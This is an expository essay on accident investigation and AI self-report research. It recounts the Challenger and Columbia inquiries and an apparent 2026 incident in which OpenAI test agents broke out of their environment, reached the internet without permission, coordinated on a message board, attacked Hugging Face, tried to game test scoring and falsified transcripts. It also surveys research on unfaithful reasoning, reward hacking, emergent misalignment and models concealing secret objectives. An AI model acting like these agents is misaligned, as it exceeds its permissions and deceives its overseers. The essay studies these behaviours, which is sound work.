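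On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that people throughout NASA had tolerated such strikes without a sound engineering reason. The tank's design requirements did not allow foam losses that could damage the shuttle, but according to CAIB, managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. Another large piece had come off a few months earlier, and NASA kept flying, partly because it wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. At a press conference a few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam, doubted that it could have been the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

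In Vaughan's view, the reforms after Challenger failed because they mainly targeted individual managers and procedures. They didn't deal with the pressure of budgets and deadlines, much of which came from the White House and Congress. NASA also later undid some of the improvements.

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. It also wanted an independent safety organisation in charge of safety staff at every level. Under this arrangement, a manager with a launch date to meet could no longer approve his own exceptions. Laws on company audits address a similar worry about auditors who depend on their clients.

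Independence wouldn't have been enough by itself. NASA already had an outside safety panel, but it inspected only occasionally and usually heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had called it serious. An authority that relies on others to judge what is worth reporting will miss the problems they wrongly dismiss.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident resulted from a mistake, although many people blamed misconduct. She drew on NASA's original documents, the presidential commission's interviews and interviews of her own. She recalls that the commission's findings of schedule pressure, broken rules and concealment suggested managers had knowingly risked lives. But her explanation fits the years of open discussion about the O-rings better than a cover-up does.

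Vaughan's account fits the evening before the launch less well. Thiokol's engineers hadn't come to see a launch in that cold as normal, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that an O-ring failure could kill the crew. Vaughan can answer that the same group had repeatedly judged the rings safe to fly, which made their late objection hard to defend. This explains why the managers found the objection unconvincing, but it doesn't show that they were right to proceed.

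Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) argue that judging someone's responsibility requires asking what he should have known as well as what he knew. A manager may have sincerely believed the rings were safe and still have been at fault for believing it. Vaughan's account mostly concerns how people came to their beliefs, so it can be correct without excusing them.

The Columbia inquiry seems to confirm Vaughan's theory, but it was not a fully independent test. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents. Some evidence from the inquiry points to silence as well as a shifted standard. Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* describes an e-mail that the shuttle manager Linda Ham sent while Columbia was still in orbit, criticising NASA's reasons for continuing to fly before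 it had solved the foam problem. The e-mail suggests that she had not fully accepted the danger as normal.

Accidents are also a biased sample. Engineers often study an anomaly and correctly conclude that it is harmless. *Probative Blindness* describes other disasters in which danger grew while people's sense of it stayed the same, including the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. But to learn how dangerous it is to accept an anomaly, researchers would also need to count the cases in which people accepted one and nothing happened.

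### Two reports on one attack

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as produce text. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it intended to be sealed.

OpenAI later admitted in a technical report that it had missed several warnings. In May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The company paused the tests, made repairs and resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling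 incidents still didn't understand how important the message board was.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The two companies did not compare findings until 20 July, after a new alert. OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack with Hugging Face's help. Stolen passwords in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

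OpenAI also invited in two organisations that study the risks of AI, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From May, including the models' training | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | Training and test records, security systems and its own staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
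| OpenAI's safeguards and response | Covered | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control over the text | Its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Agents' main purpose in the attack | To find solutions to the test | To learn how the test was scored |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had assumed that only one or two were involved.

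On motive, the two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirms that some agents were looking for solutions, although the most common reason they gave was to learn about the scoring. OpenAI also described attempts to fool the scoring. The emphasis matters for prevention because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scoring.

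Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because both relied on records from OpenAI, and OpenAI had METR's findings when it wrote its own. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as experiments. METR found no sign of more ambitious falsification but couldn't rule it out.

METR's three investigators were independent of OpenAI, but much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They spent only six days at OpenAI, too little time to read all the transcripts, so they used AI agents running on the model to analyse most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

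METR also admitted that wanting other companies to invite investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

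The outside investigation therefore tested OpenAI's account of its agents much more than its account of its own conduct. OpenAI's report does not explain the advice in June that the test could continue, and that question was outside METR's agreed scope. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but checking it was also outside METR's scope.

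### A company whose models rate their own work

Suppose an AI company asks its own model to judge, from records of the work, what share of the company's research the model leads while people only supervise. The model's ratings put the share at 2% in February and 30% in August.

If the model overrates its own contribution, both figures will be too high. But a constant bias can't easily explain the increase. If the model wrongly took credit for leading 5% of the work that people had led, the February figure would have been at least 5%, not 2%. This holds only if the same model rated similar work by the same standard in both months. A newer model might rate itself more generously, or might mistake a confidently written record of a task for evidence of who led it. The company's engineers could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, but they work for the company too, so ideally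 an outsider would rate the same sample too.

### What insiders know

Outsiders often can't find a fault without help from insiders. Only OpenAI could examine the training records, which showed that cheating had become more common as training went on. METR's investigators saw the result, but one week of transcripts couldn't have shown them how it developed. Insiders also know which records exist and what people do when the written procedure doesn't work.

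An outsider can still check whether insiders have handed over enough. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. Many transcripts had gaps, so the set recorded only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

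The outsider also has to choose which insiders to ask. Feynman interviewed engineers as well as managers at Marshall, and so learned that NASA already had a 1 in 300 estimate for engine failure. Someone who asked only management would have heard 1 in 100,000.

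## Whether language models can observe their own internal states

Researchers can record a language model's internal states while it answers a question, change one of them, and see whether the answer changes. This is close to looking inside the model's head, which an investigator can't do to see whether a manager believed the official estimate of the shuttle's safety.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers of calculation, each of which updates them using the earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then train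 it further to make it a useful assistant, which is called post-training.

Many ideas have a recognisable pattern in the activations. To find the pattern for "bread", a researcher can record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers called a vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model reads something else makes it more likely to talk about bread, even though the text has not changed.

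### Four conditions for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used such vectors to test Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. He counts a model's description of its own state as introspection only if it meets four conditions.

The description must be accurate and grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" only because it learned to say so in training. Lindsey's third condition, internality, is that the state must affect the description inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. A model that notices it has mentioned bread in every sentence is inferring its state from its behaviour, as the driver did when he needed three tries to get his arm into his coat.

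Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation, meaning that it internally represents being in a state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the stimulation favours that word. Lindsey didn't test this condition directly, but he tried to make this shortcut harder by asking the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought, since a bias towards saying "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

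Grounding matters most for diagnosis, while internality separates a model with an advantage from an outsider who reads what it has written.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the vector for one of 50 words to the model's activations. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, name the right concept and write coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

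Suppose half of all runs contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of them with no false alarms. When the model reports no injection, the chance that there was one falls only from 50% to 44%. A report of an injection is much stronger evidence, at least when injections are common. But a model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If it did, and only one run in 100 contained an injection, about 6% of its reports of an injection would be correct.

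In some failures, an injection affected the answer but the model did not report it. After an injection of the vector for "ocean", the model responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could take over the answer completely, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". After one such injection for "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

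The explanation at the start also helped. Without it, when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 responses to injections suggested introspection. A model with a real fault may not be told what to look for.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage over outsiders in predicting its own behaviour. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour from records of it. Every model predicted itself more accurately than the others predicted it. Models should have had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves if the records were all that mattered.

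Singh and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own answer by simulating itself, which means starting to work out the answer and reporting the likely result. Another model can't run the same calculation, so this would be privileged access. But it wouldn't help much with diagnosis, because a faulty model could correctly predict its own wrong answer without detecting that it was wrong.

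*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether models can introspect about grammar. It used pairs of sentences in which a small difference makes one ungrammatical, and compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences with its answer when asked directly which was correct. If models introspect, their answers should match their own probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they did not. Models did sometimes match themselves better, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of this to similarity between models.

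*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) notes that failing to find introspection doesn't prove it is absent. If the finding is right, a model may judge sentences using facts it has learned about grammar but use different knowledge when it writes. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict their own behavior.

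A model can also appear to detect a setting that it is only inferring from its own text. Comșa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly estimate its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), when the model was asked to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models.

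Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment by Li Ji-An and others, who had sorted sentences about good and bad behaviour into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some examples and asked it to sort new sentences the same way. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the word representations that enter the first layer. When they based the groups on a pattern in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group. Like the readers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the model showed no more insight into itself than an outside observer could have had.

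### Detecting a change without identifying it

In concept injection, someone who sees only the text can't tell that anything has changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models that anyone can download. They counted only coherent answers. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%.

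Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, not the near misses, such as "cake" for "bread", that it should have made if it had partial knowledge of the concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones often came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Its correct guesses therefore seem to have come largely from the injection making it more likely to say the word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

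Neither model reported an injection in runs without one, though there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But an injection can make a model agree to false statements. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to agree that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. In a setting where it made this mistake less often, it still agreed 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it agreed to any of these false statements, which suggests that some of the detection was real. An engineer who asked such a model about a list of possible faults would still get some false admissions.

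A prompt can also put a model into an unusual state. Singh and colleagues told several open models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it, without directly altering their activations. When the models could choose only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection. When the researchers added manipulation by the text as a third choice, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

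Singh and colleagues couldn't try this on the Claude models in Lindsey's experiments, which might have done better. If one of the models they did test made an admission, an engineer would be unsure whether to rewrite the prompt or look for a fault in the model.

### A learned tendency to answer "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answers in the injection test. The researchers found components, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many components in earlier layers, which make the gates less active and allow the model to answer "yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Gemma used largely different components to name the concept,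 which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

Post-training seems to have created this mechanism. Gemma's base model reported an injection about as often without one as with one. Macar and colleagues then tested OLMo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, to find out which stage made the difference. OLMo first detected injections with almost no false alarms after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

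Post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activations that leads Gemma to refuse requests. Gemma's detection rate for injections then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The table shows how reliable a model's report of no injection would be if half of all runs contained one. The studies used different settings, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

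| Model | Injections reported | False alarms | Chance of an injection after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | 42% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 11% | 0% | 47% |
| The same, without the refusal pattern | 64% | 7% | 28% |

In this test, a report of no injection from the post-trained Gemma is nearly worthless as evidence that none occurred, even though the network often contains evidence of the injection when there is one. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations, which raised its detection rate on new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms.

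Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar arrangement in smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the places, the models were right between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

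Components that Zou and colleagues call router heads help the model choose a location, while gate heads affect whether it reports one at all. When the researchers returned the gate heads to their normal activity, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the location. False alarms depended heavily on the labels. In runs without an injection, the Llama model wrongly named a location about 3% of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, compared with about 87% when they were digits in a shuffled order.

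### Does detecting a change count as introspection?

Researchers broadly agree that some models can report changes in their activations that the text doesn't reveal, but often miss them. They also agree that the results depend on the model's training, the wording of the question and the layer that the researcher alters. They disagree about what to call this ability.

Singh and colleagues think that telling an injection from a manipulative prompt wouldn't prove that a model introspects in their strong sense, because the model might still not represent its states as its own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the model's report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't simply translate the change into words.

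Whether models have privileged access to their internal states is also unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that such access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components that detect anomalies also help models report internally generated signals. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training.

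The answer affects which faults a model could find. If it can monitor its states in general, it might notice a fault it has always had. If it can only detect departures from its usual activity, it could miss a fault from its original training, because that fault would be part of its usual activity.

### When the question changes the state

Developers and researchers sometimes ask models to rate their own states on a scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with eight open models, each in 100 conversations. They trained classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's activations how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. At each turn they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

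Asking a model for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its reading after the user's ordinary next message. Asking about the length of the last answer shifted it just as much. In the cases where ratings and readings were reliably linked, readings taken before the model was asked for a rating explained 2% of the variation in ratings, and readings taken afterward explained 13.6%. Over a conversation, the readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the models' ratings of them rose.

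Adding a probe's pattern to the activations usually moved the rating in the expected direction, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But they mostly reflected the state that the question had produced, rather than the model's state beforehand. The probes may not capture everything people mean by happiness. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, though the larger models in the experiment did no better than the smaller ones.

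### Recognising noise and dropout

An injected concept has a meaning, which can influence the model's answer. Random damage avoids this problem and is closer to an ordinary malfunction. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) damaged the activations of eight open models in two ways as the models processed a sentence. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each activation.

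The researchers damaged one of two sentences and asked the models which one it was. Once the damage was strong enough, all the models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The researchers then showed the models one sentence at a time and asked whether it had been altered. No model answered "yes" for more than 12.6% of undamaged sentences. At the strongest levels of damage in this test, most models reported noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66%.

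Suppose one sentence in five is damaged and a model performs at those rates. If the model reported no damage, the chance that the sentence was damaged would fall from 20% to about 1% for strong noise and 9% for strong dropout. At the weakest levels, the chance would barely change. The damage didn't simply make the models agree with everything, since they still mostly answered "no" when asked whether an English sentence was in French.

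OLMo was good at identifying which of two sentences contained damage, but it rarely reported damage when asked a yes-or-no question about a single sentence. Training on preferred and rejected answers had made it more likely to say "no" whenever it was unsure, even on unrelated questions. The yes-or-no question therefore missed information that the choice between two sentences revealed.

Naming the type of damage was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both types as the damage got stronger, and the wording of the options still affected accuracy. Qwen3-32B recognised even the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time when the options were "dropout" and "noise", but its accuracy on noise reached 86.7% when they were "masking" and "jitter". Most of the models learned to tell the two types apart after seeing labelled examples.

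Locating damage may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added strong vectors to one of nine sentences and compared OLMo's answers with those of a simple probe trained on labelled examples. Early in OLMo's training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while OLMo did no better than chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and OLMo 89.6%. The probe also did better than chance on an untrained network. Such changes leave an obvious trace, so a model that can report them may still be unable to report subtler facts about how it works.

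In the single-sentence tests, Fornasiere and colleagues used only damage mild enough that the models still answered at least 95% of easy comprehension questions correctly. They also damaged only the activations for the sentence, so the model, unlike a drunk driver, still had undamaged activations to use when it read the question. A closer test would continue the damage while the model reads and answers the question. Lindsey's injections did continue while Claude answered, and the strongest sometimes left it unable to address the question.

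## Whether a language model can report a fault that training gave it

When researchers inject a concept into a language model or add noise to its activations, they don't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every calculation the model makes. Training that gives a model a fault does change them, and the model then uses the changed weights to answer questions about itself. Similarly, a stroke can both paralyse an arm and damage the patient's awareness of the paralysis.

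A model asked about a fault that training gave it may still answer correctly. The training could change both the model's behaviour and how it describes itself, or only its behaviour. Training that rewarded denials could also teach the model to hide the change. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a known fault through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) and then asking the model about itself.

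### Models that rate themselves as harmful

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models made harmful by fine-tuning can report the change. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then asked each version to rate itself, for example by choosing between "good" and "evil" or giving a number, without showing it examples of its own behaviour.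 On a scale from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned), the original models rated themselves 0.04 on average and the harmful versions 0.53.

Vaugrante and colleagues then tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers and secure code. The average self-rating fell to 0.19, but some models' behaviour improved much less than their self-ratings did. Across the three models trained on wrong trivia, self-rated harmfulness fell by about three quarters, from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell by only about two fifths, from 0.71 to 0.43. The measured scores count the worst of ten answers to each question, so they exaggerate how harmful the models usually were. Even so, an engineer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more complete than it was.

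### Similar faults, opposite self-reports

Results from two kinds of bad training can't show whether self-ratings would match behaviour after other kinds. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different set of harmful examples. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and had another model judge the answers. They also showed each version 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a clearly aligned AI system and one of a clearly misaligned one, and asked which system it resembled more.

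The table shows the results, and the last column is for a second model, Llama 3.1 70B. Where three versions share a range, all their results fall within it.

| Harmful training set | Qwen chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer from Qwen in ten tries | Llama chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% |
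| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% | 14% |

Of six versions of Qwen, three correctly described themselves as misaligned almost every time. The other three wrongly reported no problem every time, although two of them were among the most harmful of the six. Asking them again would not have helped, because their answers never changed.

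If a version gives harmful answers only occasionally, its report that it is more like the aligned system might be correct. All the versions gave fewer harmful answers in a single try than in the worst of ten, so this may partly justify the report from the version trained on insecure code, but it is a weaker justification for the other two. Weckauff and colleagues also showed each version one of its real answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The version trained on risky financial advice picked its own clearly harmful answers 99% of the time. The version trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time, and the security and legal versions showed the same pattern.

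The self-ratings were more informative than the choice between descriptions. The three versions that called themselves aligned rated their misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. An engineer who compared each version's rating with the original's would have seen that all six versions had changed. But harmless extra training might also raise the ratings, and an engineer who saw a faulty version's rating of 0.28 without the original's might have found it reassuring.

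A model that correctly calls itself misaligned may not have examined itself. Weckauff and colleagues draw on a theory by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and adjusts the one it presents to users. If fine-tuning rewards reckless financial advice, it also strengthens the character of someone who would give such advice and who is probably malicious in other ways. The model can then answer that it is misaligned because a malicious assistant would give that answer. This doesn't require access to its internal states, though Weckauff and colleagues don't rule out that such access plays a part.

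The three versions that called themselves aligned show that the character doesn't always change along with the behaviour, so an engineer can't rely on such reports. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens traits that lead to harmful answers but not the traits that shape what a model says about itself. They don't know which features of the data cause this.

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for this separation in the activations. Harmful and harmless answers differed along one direction, and self-ratings as misaligned or aligned differed along another. In all six versions the two directions were nearly at right angles, so activations could move far along one without moving much along the other. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. The angle can't explain why three versions gave false reports, because it was also close to a right angle in the three that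 gave correct ones. Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions will also usually be nearly at right angles.

The direction for harmful behaviour in the version trained on medical advice was similar to the directions in the legal and security versions, scoring 0.70 to 0.72 on a measure where 1 means identical. Yet the medical version called itself misaligned and the other two called themselves aligned, so similar internal signs of harmful behaviour can accompany opposite self-reports.

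Bad training can also disturb a model's answers to much simpler questions about itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned versions of three models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave a wide variety of answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. Nearly all also did little better than chance at telling their own summaries of news articles from another model's. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises a model's usual character rather than replacing it with a coherent evil one.

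"Who are you?" is a useful test question because the engineer already knows the right answer and doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement of its own morals. However, GPT-4.1 still identified itself correctly after training on insecure code, and the disturbance appeared only when Tagade and colleagues told it to answer in the form of computer code.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A fault might show up in that text even if the model wouldn't mention it when asked about itself. But checking the reasoning for faults works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it shows what caused the answer.

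Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Unlike the stocking study, this method gives good evidence about what influenced a single answer.

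In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and more than 40,000 runs. The share of influential hints that these models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

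These percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The 2025 and 2026 figures therefore can't show precisely how much models have improved, but the range in Young's results is much too wide to result from the classification method.

Another result from Chen and colleagues, which Young also describes, bears more directly on faults from training. When training rewards a model for correct answers, the model may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. When Chen and colleagues' training made models rely more on hints to do this, the models' reasoning admitted it less than 2% of the time, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly every case.

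*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to an argument that it then writes down and actually uses. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint that had no influence, such as when it compares its finished answer with the hinted one. Leaving out the hint still matters for diagnosis, even when the rest of the reasoning is accurate, because the engineer wants to know about the shortcut.

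### Not knowing and not telling

A model that doesn't mention a hint may have no usable information about the hint's influence, or it may have the information and not report it. An engineer needs to know which, because encouraging honesty can help only with the second problem.

Models' written reasoning sometimes provides direct evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning with final answers in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models.

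| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

In more than half the cases, the model wrote about the hint and then left it out of the answer, so the information was available. The omission isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In the 11.8% of cases with no acknowledgement anywhere, the text can't show whether the model lacked the information or had it in its activations without writing it down.

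One remedy for models that don't report their misbehaviour is to train them to admit it. Weckauff and colleagues mention two approaches, teaching models to write a separate "confession" and self-report fine-tuning, which Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) developed in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it much longer tasks with a secret aim, such as sharing the user's location with an outsider while planning a day trip, and told it to keep the aim confidential.

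The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective when asked afterwards. The trained version admitted it almost every time, and made false admissions in no more than 1% of runs without a hidden objective. Its combined score for catching real cases and avoiding false alarms was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the ordinary model. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task. But it carried out hidden objectives as readily as before the training.

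This is strong evidence that training can overcome an instruction to hide something. But the secret aim came from the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had read. Li and colleagues warn that a model might learn an aim from training without being able to describe it. The training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient in general. It followed its developer's instructions over a user's 61% of the time, down from 72%, so some of the extra honesty may have come from ignoring the order to keep quiet.

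Li and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps to distinguish a model that doesn't know about its fault from one that knows but doesn't report it. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so that it apparently believed that answer. They trained one version to say, correctly, that the answer was false. This contradicted the model's belief, and most of the honesty about secret aims disappeared. They trained another version to say that the wrong answer was right, which matched its belief, and much of the honesty came back.

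Self-report fine-tuning, when it succeeds, seems to teach a model to report what it already believes. Suppose faulty training has taught a medical model that a dangerous dose is safe. Self-report fine-tuning might make the model admit that it was hiding something, but it would still report that its advice about the dose was correct, because it believes that.

### Training a model to describe what it has learned

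Other researchers have trained models to report behaviour that comes from fine-tuning and doesn't appear in their instructions. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that each version would describe its own habit with the adapter attached. They could then attach the adapter to new versions and ask what those had learned.

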